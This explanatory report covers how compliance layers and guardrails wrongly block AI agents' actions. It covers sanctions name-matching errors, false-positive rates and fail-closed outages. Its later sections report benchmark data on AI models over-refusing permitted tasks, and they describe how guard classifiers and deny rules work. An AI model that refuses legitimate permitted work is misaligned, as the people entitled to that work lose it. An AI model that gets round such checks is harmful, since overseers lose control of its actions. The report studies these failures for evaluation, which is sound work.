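# Harm caused by automated compliance blocks on AI agents

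## How a compliance layer blocks an AI agent's action

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with little further help. Firms use agents to buy goods, pay invoices and negotiate contracts, and they often place software called a compliance layer between the agent and the outside world. This layer checks each action the agent proposes against rules, which may come from sanctions law, a spending limit or the firm's own purchasing policy, and can block it. The layer is meant to prevent violations, but its blocks can also do harm. A supplier may lose a customer because of a mistaken block, or a factory may stand idle for lack of a part, and the people affected may never learn why.

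*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, finds no consensus on what an agent is, but says agents generally plan with some independence and act over several steps towards a user's goal. Companies already use such agents to deal with suppliers. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pactum automates a large number of smaller supplier negotiations for firms such as Walmart, and warns that adoption is outpacing governance. A trade article, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), also reports that agents now negotiate terms and close deals at scale.

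### From proposal to verdict

In an invented case, a packing line in a food factory needs a new $40 valve. The factory's AI purchasing agent chooses a small supplier that has the part in stock. The supplier's name resembles that of a sanctioned firm, but the two companies are unconnected.

The language model in an agent can only produce text. To act, it needs tools, which are programs that search a catalogue, write to a database or place an order. The model requests a tool by writing its name and the details to fill in, which is known as a tool call. For the valve, the call contains the name of the ordering tool, the supplier, the part, the quantity and the price. Another program, the orchestrator, reads the call and runs the tool. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, puts the control between the model and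 its tools because the model has no other way to reach the outside world.

A check at the handover is reliable only if the agent can't bypass it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent itself calls the checker and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker still, according to the same paper, because it makes a forbidden order less likely but doesn't stop the order if the agent proposes it anyway. Amazon sells an enforced layer, which has been generally available since March 2026 according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a firm attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule expressly permits.

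Checks differ in how much information they use. Simple access control depends on who is acting and the type of action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives a general form, the function π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ). Its inputs are the agent *A*, the path *P* of steps so far, the proposed step *s\** and the state Σ that the agent shares with other processes, and it returns how likely a violation is. Even a check that needs little computation can depend on earlier actions. The monitor in *RATION* (2026), a system for risk-based access control, keeps running totals, so an order that is harmless alone can still break a cumulative limit.

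The check may be a rule or a classifier. A rule always gives the same answer to the same request. For example, a rule in Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses, might allow bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. A classifier is a model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends tool calls through a classifier whose rules are written in ordinary prose. This has been the default on several plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Sapien* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model write a policy for each task before the agent starts and an enforcer test every call against it. Sanctions screening uses an explicit list of names but has to allow for variant spellings. Somebody must therefore choose how similar a name must be to count as a match, and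 the valve supplier's trouble starts with that choice.

Most existing systems run the check just before the tool call leaves the firm. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) counts seven points at which a layer could step in, from the agent's first plan to the final audit record, and calls this one the last point at which it can block an action without having to undo anything. It is also a poor point at which to judge the action, because the layer has less information about what the agent was trying to achieve. It has an order to a firm with a suspicious name, but perhaps no information about the broken packing line.

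### The verdicts, and what makes a block hard

The check ends in a verdict. Five cover most of what current designs can do.

| Verdict | What happens to the valve order |
|---|---|
| Allow | The order goes out as the agent wrote it. |
| Allow with changes | The layer cuts the quantity from ten valves to one, say, and sends the order. |
| Hold | The order waits until some condition is met, such as a fresh copy of the sanctions list, or until the agent has reconsidered. |
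| Escalate | The order waits while a person or a stronger check decides. |
| Block | The order does not go out, and the agent receives a refusal. |

Systems differ in how they can respond to an agent's action. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, has three outcomes: allow, prompt and deny. Tallam thinks allow and deny alone are too crude, since indiscriminate blocking makes an agent useless, and proposes six finer interventions: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's powers, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back afterwards. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and Tallam would require explicit authorisation for these.

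A refusal is a hard block when it takes effect at once, with no review and no way for the agent or its user to proceed. Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code distinguishes between "soft deny" and "hard deny" rules. A user can clear a "soft deny" rule by asking for the exact action. For example, a request to tidy up a code repository does not authorise the agent to overwrite its history, but a request to force that overwrite does. A "hard deny" rule blocks the action whatever the user asked for, with no exceptions. Administrators can also add rules that block a call before it reaches the classifier, or rules that always require the user's approval.

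The effect of a block depends largely on what happens next. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) give the agent corrective feedback and let it try again. If the retries run out, they block the call permanently and send a human an alert with the full history. *RATION* blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule and reports the rule to the agent. If a call crosses a softer behavioural threshold, *RATION* only holds it while the agent reconsiders. *Sapien* returns denials to the agent instead of escalating them, on the grounds that escalation shifts enforcement work onto the user.

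An agent that is refused one valve may buy a similar valve elsewhere. The factory then gets its part, but nobody reviews the name match, and the supplier loses a sale without knowing it. The gateway that AWS describes can leave even less of a trace, because it hides from the agent any tool that the policy would always refuse. If a supplier's shop were one of those tools, the agent would never try it, so there would be no refusal to count.

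### Counting the errors

To define the terms, suppose agents propose 10,000 orders, 100 of which are actually forbidden. These counts are invented.

| | Forbidden orders | Permitted orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the order | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Check lets it through | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 198 permitted orders that the check flags are false positives, a term that also covers innocent parties classified as forbidden. The 10 violations it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted orders that the check flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged orders that are real violations, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. The base rate is the share of all checked orders that are violations, here 1%. Because violations are so rare, more than two-thirds of the flagged orders are permitted ones, even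 though the check flags only 2% of permitted orders.

A flagged action can still go ahead. If a buyer at the factory reviews the valve order and releases it an hour later, the false positive delays the order by an hour. If the layer refuses the order because of the false positive, the refusal is a wrongful block. A refusal under a rule that does not apply to the case is also a wrongful block. Over-refusal comes from the AI model itself, which declines a request it should have carried out, whatever the compliance layer would have done.

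Sorting orders into the table's two columns can be hard because the same action may be permitted at one time and forbidden at another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of eight guardrail configurations, gives the example of a refund that is allowed while an employee's delegation is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. A check that examines only the refund will get one of these cases wrong. The paper also warns that users who repeatedly encounter false denials may switch the guardrail off, so false positives can lead to missed violations.

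### Four ways a refusal does harm

**The check matches the wrong party.** The valve supplier's name is close to a name on the sanctions list, and the layer treats the two firms as one. *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), from the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, explains that software may flag transactions unconnected with any target, and that human intervention then "becomes critical". Unless the match is exact or there is other knowledge that the hit is genuine, OFAC recommends against blocking the transaction before discussing it with the office. It also gives a close name more weight if the customer is in the same area as the listed party. A layer that turns every close name into a hard block leaves out the human review that the guidance relies on.

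**The factory's rule is wider than the law.** In this case, the sanctions cover one named firm, but the factory's rule bars every supplier from that firm's home country. The valve supplier is based there, so the layer identifies it correctly and refuses the sale, although the law permits it. This is overcompliance, which means refusing lawful dealings to avoid any risk of breaking the law. An audit can easily miss it because the refusal follows the factory's rulebook and is a false positive only when measured against the law.

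Rules can also block more than their authors intended. AWS gives the example of one rule that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so gold customers can't get the refunds that the first rule permits. Automated analysis can catch such a conflict before the rules take effect, but it can't determine whether a consistent rule goes further than the law requires.

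**The rule lacks an exception that the case needs.** The factory vets every new supplier for ten days before the first order. The rule is sensible, and the layer correctly applies it to the new valve supplier. But the packing line cannot run without the valve, and a purchasing manager would have waived the wait for a $40 part. Policy languages can express such waivers. Cedar has an "unless" clause, and *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes dispensation, a release from a duty, a basic element alongside permission, prohibition and obligation. But someone still has to foresee the case and write the clause, and a hard block leaves no one to waive the rule on the spot.

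**The layer fails and blocks every order.** Sometimes the server that holds the sanctions list stops responding. The layer then can't clear any supplier, so it blocks the valve order and every other order in the queue, regardless of supplier. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes a system that denies an action after any internal error, timeout or missing rule. Tallam also makes this "fail-closed" behaviour the default.

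A failure of this type hit Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, though no AI agent was involved. In an account that its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google blamed Service Control, the system that checks each request against policies and quotas. A policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking program in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty path within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage disrupted Ventrata's checkout orders and payments, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of outage reports for services including Spotify and Discord. Google promised to make the system "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. That is reasonable for quotas,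 but a sanctions check that failed open would let forbidden payments through for as long as the fault lasted.

Failures can also be hard to spot afterwards. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's classifier returns no verdict, the software denies the action but leaves it off the list of recent denials that users can review and retry. The main sign that the classifier did not judge the action is a note in the conversation.

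The damage may spread beyond the order. Supplier exclusion is a firm's loss of a customer or market because a compliance check blocks dealings with it, and it becomes serious if many buyers use the same list or software. IMDA already counts biased vendor selection among the risks of purchasing agents, and a compliance layer adds a second point at which a small vendor can be excluded. A cascade begins if the idle packing line delays the factory's customers, and then their customers. Recourse is the means for a blocked party to learn of the block, contest it and have it corrected. Where recourse exists, the reversal rate (the share of contested decisions that are overturned) gives some idea of how often the blocks were wrong, but it covers only those who knew enough to complain.

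### The evidence on AI agents

As of December 2026, no public dataset appears to measure how often AI agents' guardrails exclude suppliers. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) comes closest. It assessed how ready 330 merchants were to serve shopping agents, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in such assessments. A shop can be fully prepared for agents and still lose every order because of a name match on the buyer's side, so readiness doesn't measure exclusion.

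Benchmarks measure these errors more directly. *StepGuard* (2026) analyzes its guard's 575 mistakes on test sets, of which 307 were false positives and 268 were missed violations. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of the false positives, a group that could easily include a purchase order. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but also flag 29.3% of benign runs. Both results come from constructed tasks that involved no real suppliers.

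Figures from live use come from vendors and mostly concern programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* states that the classifier may occasionally block benign actions but gives no rate. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats under its automatic review led to at least one interruption, whereas some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The lower figure doesn't establish an improvement, because it is a share of chats rather than actions. Neither figure separates wrongful blocks from justified ones.

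The better records of harm to real firms and people come from older systems: sanctions screening at banks, customs detention and content moderation. Sanctions screening is the closest to the valve case, since a purchasing agent's compliance layer may check the same lists and do the same kind of name matching. The two are less alike after a refusal, because a bank customer whose payment fails will usually notice and ask why, while an agent can move on to the next supplier in seconds. Banks' error rates do not measure how often agents do this.

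## Why screening systems flag so many innocent parties

Sanctions screening searches for names, and many innocent people and firms have names that resemble a sanctioned one. Very few of the customers and payments that a bank checks involve a sanctioned party, so most of the parties flagged are innocent, even when the system is accurate. Banks can tolerate this because an analyst usually reviews an alert before the bank refuses anyone, but an AI agent's compliance layer may have no analyst to review its alerts.

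### From the list to the analyst

Governments publish lists of the people and organisations they have sanctioned. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) counts 7,103 entries on the British and European Union lists for individuals with a date of birth and a name in Latin letters. Many records contain little beyond a name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) covers about a million records from 293 sanctions lists and similar sources, and the typical record has only five fields filled in.

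The system first standardizes the name it is checking, for example by removing punctuation and writing out abbreviations. It then compares the name with those on the list and gives each pair a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100. The score may also include other details. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) describes a common Dutch practice in which the name makes up 70% of the score, and the date and place of birth 15% each. The search tool on OFAC's website scores only the name. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, it compares full names by spelling and their separate parts by both spelling and sound, then keeps the higher score.

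A screening system raises an alert when a match's score reaches a chosen threshold. OFAC declines to recommend a threshold because the facts of each search differ. According to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, most users of one program for screening trade partners set the threshold at 80%, and matches above that level go to review. *Tuning the matching algorithm* lists a default of 0.7 for one model from OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned parties. These settings are hard to compare because each algorithm has its own scale.

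The payment or application then waits while an analyst investigates. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* advises first checking whether the match is to a sanctions list, since the software may also search other lists, such as the World Bank's list of debarred firms. Under the bank policy in Huyut's test, an analyst may dismiss an alert only on clear evidence, such as a date of birth that conflicts with every date on the list. Doubtful cases go to a second investigator.

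### How a near-match gets its score

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. Suppose the list contains "Havin Bank" and a payment names an unrelated firm, "Haven Banking". One substitution turns "Havin" into "Haven", and three insertions turn "Bank" into "Banking". The longer name has 13 characters, including the space, so these four edits give a similarity of 1 − 4/13, or about 69 out of 100.

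Jaro-Winkler looks for characters that two names share in roughly the same positions and gives extra weight to a shared beginning. If the names have lengths *a* and *b* and share *m* characters, and *t* measures how many of those are out of order, the first part of the score is

(*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3.

The two bank names share nine characters in the same order, which gives (9/10 + 9/13 + 1)/3 = 0.864. The "i" in "Havin" does not count as a match because the only "i" in "Haven Banking" is too far along. The second part of Jaro-Winkler adds a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 for each identical letter at the start, up to four. Both names begin with "Hav", so the final score is 0.864 + 0.3 × 0.136 = 0.905, or 90.5 out of 100. At a threshold of 80, Jaro-Winkler flags Haven Banking but edit distance does not.

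*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, by US Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025), gives more pairs of similar names. The table shows the results of applying the same two formulas to three of those pairs, without tidying the text first.

| Listed name | Name to check | Same party? | Edit distance | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havin Bank | Haven Banking | No | 69.2 | 90.5 |
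| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd | Yes | 77.8 | 95.6 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellat Ins. Co. | Yes | 54.2 | 88.2 |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellot Insurance Corp. | No | 79.2 | 88.9 |

Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent firms but misses real matches. With Jaro-Winkler, a threshold of 90 no longer flags Mellot Insurance, but it still flags Haven Banking and misses the real match, which scores 88.2. Edit distance does worse on the insurers. The innocent insurer scores 79, while the sanctioned one scores 54 under its abbreviated name, so any threshold low enough to catch the sanctioned insurer also flags the innocent one.

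Writing out abbreviations helps. Once "Ltd" becomes "Limited", the two versions of Havin Bank's name are identical. But Allen and Hatfield's 17 replacements for company names don't include "Ins.", and even with those replacements, edit distance scores the real Mellat match only slightly higher than the innocent firm, 75 to 71.

The same trade-off appears in larger tests of fuzzy matching, the name for methods like these two that accept approximate matches. When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold from 80 to 95, the fuzzy methods became more precise but found a much smaller share of the real matches. One version of Kim and Yang's program caught every sanctioned party at a threshold of 85 but missed one at 90, because "Roshan Shirkat" scored 89.79.

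Fuzzy matching is less reliable for names from other languages. In Huyut's test, at a threshold of 85, it found every listed person who appeared under an exact name, but only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A lower threshold would probably find more of them but also produce more alerts about innocent customers.

Sometimes no name-matching threshold can distinguish an innocent person from a listed one, because the two have the same name. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons contains two men called Khalid Mehmood. A rule-based matcher that Smith and colleagues tested scored the pair at 0.98 out of 1, although the men have different national ID numbers and different fathers. An innocent Khalid Mehmood who opened a bank account would match both men perfectly on name.

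### Why rare matches make most alerts false

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bank screens one million payments, of which 10 involve a sanctioned party. The system detects 95% of those and flags 0.1% of the permitted payments. It would flag about 1,000 permitted payments and only 9 or 10 sanctioned ones, because the base rate of sanctioned payments is so low.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds small. Applied to 999,990 permitted payments, it gives about 1,000 false alarms. The system also catches 9.5 of the sanctioned payments on average, so its precision is 9.5/1,009.5, or just under 1%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

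precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The earlier example of 10,000 purchase orders had a false-positive rate 20 times as high, yet its precision was 31% because the base rate was higher. One in 100 of those orders was forbidden, compared with one in 100,000 payments here.

Even if better software cut false alarms by 92%, about 80 would remain, and the share of alerts that are genuine would rise only to about 11%. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the system could flag no more than about one in 105,000 permitted payments.

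Longer lists also produce more false matches, because every name is another chance of one. Even a system with a very low error rate, wrongly matching about one in every 10 million pairs of names, will flag 0.1% of permitted payments if the list has 10,000 names.

A test set with many true matches can make a matcher look much more precise than it would be at a bank. In Smith and colleagues' study, about 77% of the pairs in the dataset were true matches. The rule-based matcher found 99% of them with a precision of 84%, which implies that it wrongly joined about 61% of the pairs that were different. An earlier filter had removed the obviously different records, so this error rate would be far lower for ordinary customers. The 84% precision wouldn't carry over to a bank either, because it depends on true matches being common.

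### What language models can improve

Allen and Hatfield tested whether language models can separate the near-matches that fuzzy methods confuse. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, 689 in all, and compared each with four others:

- an identical copy
- a random, clearly different name or address
- a variant of the same name or address
- a similar name or address that belongs to someone else

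For example, "345 E. Railway Avenue" should match "345 East Railway Ave." but not "345 W. Railway Street". GPT-4o wrote the near-matches, and the researchers reviewed them in small batches. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model tested.

The test covered eight language models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100. The strongest fuzzy-matching method cleaned up the text first, then chose among several matching algorithms based on the length of the names. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than this method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives, with the same gain in detection. Changing the threshold had little effect on the language models' results because most of their scores were close to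 0 or 100.

Part of the models' advantage in detection came from untidy text. On raw text, they found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. Tidying the text cut that advantage to about 17% but hardly changed the reduction in false positives.

The drawback of the larger models is that they are slow. They took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven thousandths of a second. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, a model would need 75 minutes to check a single payment against a list of 10,000 names one by one.

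Allen and Hatfield therefore built a two-step system that sends only uncertain pairs to a language model. An exact match scores 100. The best fuzzy method scores every other pair, and the system treats a score below 45 as no match and one above 98 as a match. The language model judges the rest. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest models roughly halved the remaining time. The system should save even more time in real traffic, where nearly all pairs are clearly different.

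The design counts two people with identical names as a match in the first step, before any model evaluates the pair. The test could not reveal this weakness. Allen and Hatfield left personal names out of it because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them.

Other features made the test easier than a bank's work. A language model invented the near-matches, and other language models may be especially good at recognising such variations. All the entries came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half of the comparisons were true matches, far more than in real traffic. The researchers also chose the limits of 45 and 98 based on the results of the same test. The 92% is a good reason to try language models, but a bank can't use it to predict how many false alarms it would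 have left.

Other tests support the fall in false positives better than the gain in detection. Smith and colleagues used real records that professional analysts had labelled. Their results imply that a language model small enough to run locally wrongly matched fewer than 5% of the pairs of records that belonged to different parties, compared with 61% for the rule-based matcher, again a cut of more than 90%. But the model missed 2.1% of the true matches, while the matcher missed only 0.6%. Different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement about detection. The fuzzy methods in the Federal Reserve test missed many true matches at high thresholds, which left room for improvement, whereas this matcher missed almost none.

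Huyut tested the screening of personal names on 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were listed people. Fuzzy matching flagged 1,653 innocent customers. A simple rule that cleared every alert with a conflicting date of birth reduced that number to 298, and three language models reduced it to between 7 and 206. The models also cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had set off alerts. The simple rule cleared about as many, but none once Huyut excluded 21 invented customers with faulty dates. Huyut concludes that banks should use such models only after a fixed check of dates, and should refer any doubt about a name to the second investigator.

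OpenSanctions takes similar care when it merges duplicate records in its own database. In *How LLMs are changing screening*, it describes two models that judge each pair separately, one of them instructed to look for reasons to distrust the proposed decision. If their decisions differ, a person decides. One pair of Austrian records had a similarity score of 0.97, but the model detected that the two deputies served on the councils of different villages, Schlins and Schruns.

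### Where "over 90% false" comes from

Writers on sanctions screening often state that more than 90% of alerts are false. Kim and Yang do so without measuring the figure or citing a source. *Instant Payments*, an ACAMS Today article for specialists in financial crime, gives the figure as "up to 90%", which makes it a maximum rather than a minimum, and credits the consultancy McKinsey. The article also applies the figure to transaction monitoring, which usually means searching for suspicious patterns of payments rather than matching names.

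The share of false alerts depends on whether one counts customers or matches. In their main experiment, Kim and Yang ran 500 customer records, 50 of them for sanctioned parties, through a simple screening program. It flagged 205 customers, of whom 161, or 79%, were innocent. One customer can match many entries on the sanctions list, and the innocent customers produced 4,618 matches, compared with only 146 correct ones. About 97% of the individual matches were therefore false. Neither percentage would hold at a bank, where far fewer than one customer in ten is under sanctions.

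The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate from payment providers, who told the European Commission during a consultation on instant euro transfers that 99.8% of the payments their systems flagged were false positives. The providers had an interest in a high figure, since the Commission was considering whether to relieve them of some screening. But the estimate is plausible, since about 99% of the alerts are false in the invented example of one million payments.

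These percentages describe alerts, most of which bank analysts clear, so they are a poor measure of how many innocent customers a bank refuses. In the same example, 99.9% of permitted payments go through without an alert, and an analyst can still release the other 1,000.

### When the alert becomes the refusal

Instant euro payments must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for an analyst to review alerts. Providers that screened each payment therefore rejected it as an instant payment whenever it set off an alert. According to the European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022), inefficient screening led 11 providers to reject between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, with an average of 3.5%, and 99.8% of the rejections were wrong. With about 15 million such payments a year, each percentage point meant about 150,000 payments that did not arrive as intended.

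The same providers rejected close to 0% of ordinary transfers, where analysts had time to clear the alerts. The comparison is imperfect because banks in some countries do not screen every domestic transfer. Even so, the gap suggests that false alarms became refusals more because of a lack of review than because of poor matching.

The European Union responded by changing when the check takes place. Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* explains that since 9 January 2025, providers have had to move away from screening each instant payment within the EU for certain sanctions. They regularly check their own customers against the lists instead, so an analyst can resolve a false match while no payment is waiting. In guidance from September 2022, OFAC instead encouraged taking a suspicious payment out of the automated process to give the bank time to investigate.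 It warned that banks unable to exchange information about an alert might otherwise block large numbers of payments with no link to sanctions.

An AI agent's compliance layer can cause the same problem with less justification, because an order for a valve doesn't have to go through in ten seconds. If a layer turned every alert in the invented example into a hard block, it would refuse about 1,000 permitted payments to stop nine or ten forbidden ones, or roughly 105 wrongful blocks for each violation stopped. Even with 92% fewer false alarms, there would be more than eight wrongful blocks for each violation stopped.

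Checking customers in advance would only partly help an agent. It works for instant payments because the bank at each end knows its own customer. A factory can also vet its regular suppliers in advance, but an agent that finds a new supplier may have only a name and an address from a web shop. A company registration number could settle many of these cases if the seller supplies one and the list entry includes it.

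A firm that sets its match threshold at 80% and has analysts review every match is mainly deciding how much work to give them. If the firm later connects the software to an agent and lets each alert block the order, the same threshold determines which suppliers it refuses. Raising the threshold would spare some innocent suppliers but let more sanctioned ones through, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

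Automatic blocks also make errors harder to measure. When an analyst clears an alert, this creates a record that the match was false, and the bank can use such records to adjust its system. A blocked agent that buys elsewhere leaves no such record, so the factory can count the orders it blocked but can't tell how many it blocked wrongly.

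## How often AI guardrails block permitted actions

Laboratory tests can count wrongful blocks that a firm would miss in live use, because researchers decide in advance which actions are permitted. Results range from a simulation in which no permitted action failed to a test in which a stack of safeguards refused every harmless request. Much of the difference comes from the choice of test cases. Several tests deliberately use harmless requests that look dangerous, so they show what triggers wrongful blocks better than they predict how many an ordinary purchasing agent would face.

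### Blocked by the layer or refused by the model

Suppose the factory's agent reports that it couldn't order the valve. The compliance layer may have wrongly blocked the order, or the language model may have wrongly refused to place it. The user can't tell which happened, because in both cases the valve doesn't arrive and the model writes the explanation.

The layer's log shows whether the layer blocked the order. Over-refusal leaves no entry because the model never proposed the order, so a firm that counts only logged refusals will miss over-refusal completely. Commercial models are harder to study because the provider may run its own filters around the model. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested only models they could run themselves, partly because such filters can block a test request, in which case the researcher measures the filter instead of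 the model.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever part of the system stopped it, because the source makes no difference to the user. The source does matter to whoever has to fix the problem, since an administrator can change a rule in the outer check, but a model's over-refusal usually comes from its training. One way to tell the two apart is to compare results on the same tasks with and without the outer check.

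### Permitted tasks that look risky

A model that fails a permitted task may have refused it, or may simply be unable to do it. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, tried to control for ability by writing each task in four versions. All four use the same tools and a similar workflow, but they differ in whether the action looks risky and whether it is authorised. An invented purchasing task shows the idea:

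| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Pay an approved supplier for a valve | Pay a valve invoice whose bank details belong to an employee |
| Looks risky | Send an urgent payment to a new account that the finance director has approved | Send company money to a private account and hide the transfer |

The researchers started from an openly harmful task and disguised it as routine work. They also wrote a safe version of the task, then added alarming language to it without changing what the agent had to do. The agent received the instruction, the tools and the state of a simulated environment, but was not told which version it had. It could discover some of the facts that determined whether an action was allowed only as it worked. A language model then scored the full record of each run.

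The test has 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks, and covers 17 combinations of models and agent software. These are some of the results:

| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
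| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

These are completion rates, so the 71.3% of tasks that GPT-5.5 failed were not all refusals. Comparing the two Qwen models gives some idea of how much refusal contributes to failure. The "uncensored" version completed 53 percentage points more of the authorised tasks than the original, a gap that lack of ability can't explain. "Uncensored" usually means that someone has altered a model to refuse less. This version was also much worse at avoiding forbidden actions.

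However, this trade-off depends on the model and the software around it. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the disguised forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the authorised ones. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks, with no loss of safety on the disguised ones, when it ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that pushes the model to keep using its tools until the task is done.

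Yang and colleagues also tested agents with GuardAgent, an earlier external guard that writes a program from a set of safety requirements and uses it to check the agent's tool calls. With the guard, GPT-5.5 completed only 18.2% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, 10.5 percentage points fewer than without it. Its safety on the disguised forbidden tasks rose by just 0.4 points, because it was already near the maximum. The other three models gained 7 to 8 points of safety. Of these, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 completed nearly 12 points fewer of the authorised tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed, and Qwen3.5-397B completed slightly more. The amount of permitted work lost to a guard therefore depends on the model, and a firm can't infer it from a test on a different one.

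The researchers had more success with a small model that rewrites the agent's reasoning just before it acts, either to steer it away from a forbidden step or to correct a mistaken refusal. Across ten configurations, this raised completion of the risky-looking tasks by an average of 18.2 points. GPT-5.5's completion rate rose from 28.7% to 57.8%, but its safety across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The researchers trained the small model on tasks built in the same way as the test tasks, which may have inflated the result.

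These figures don't measure how often agents fail at everyday work. About half of the families concern cybercrime, and only 99 concern fraud, the category closest to purchasing. The scoring is also fairly rough. Human ratings of helpfulness were within one point of the automatic score in 91% of comparisons, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3, and one point can separate a pass from a fail.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal more directly, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns where permission could change partway through, for example because an approval expired. The researchers counted an over-refusal when the agent needlessly refused a permitted task or restricted it enough to spoil the result. Rates for the 13 models ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 17%.

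Mistral Large 3 also had the highest rate of unsafe completions, 58%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, 2%. Most of these models seem to have differed in how well they could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. If caution alone explained over-refusal, the models that refused too much should have been the safest. Claude Opus 4.6 looks more like a cautious model, with 17% over-refusal but only 4% unsafe completions. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary.

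### When stating a permission backfires

A user who expects a refusal may explain that the task is authorised, but in at least one setting this seems to have made refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests to chat models from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models, which date from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

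Cybersecurity defenders have to talk about attacks, and this wording often led the models to refuse. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate for other requests (11.2%). Refusals were most common for system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker can use them (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused no requests to analyse logs, which requires few attack-related words.

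The models' refusals tracked a prompt's overall meaning more closely than its particular words. The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning, and another to predict them from the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572. A defender who replaced "exploit" with a milder word might therefore still get a refusal, because the request would still resemble a harmful one.

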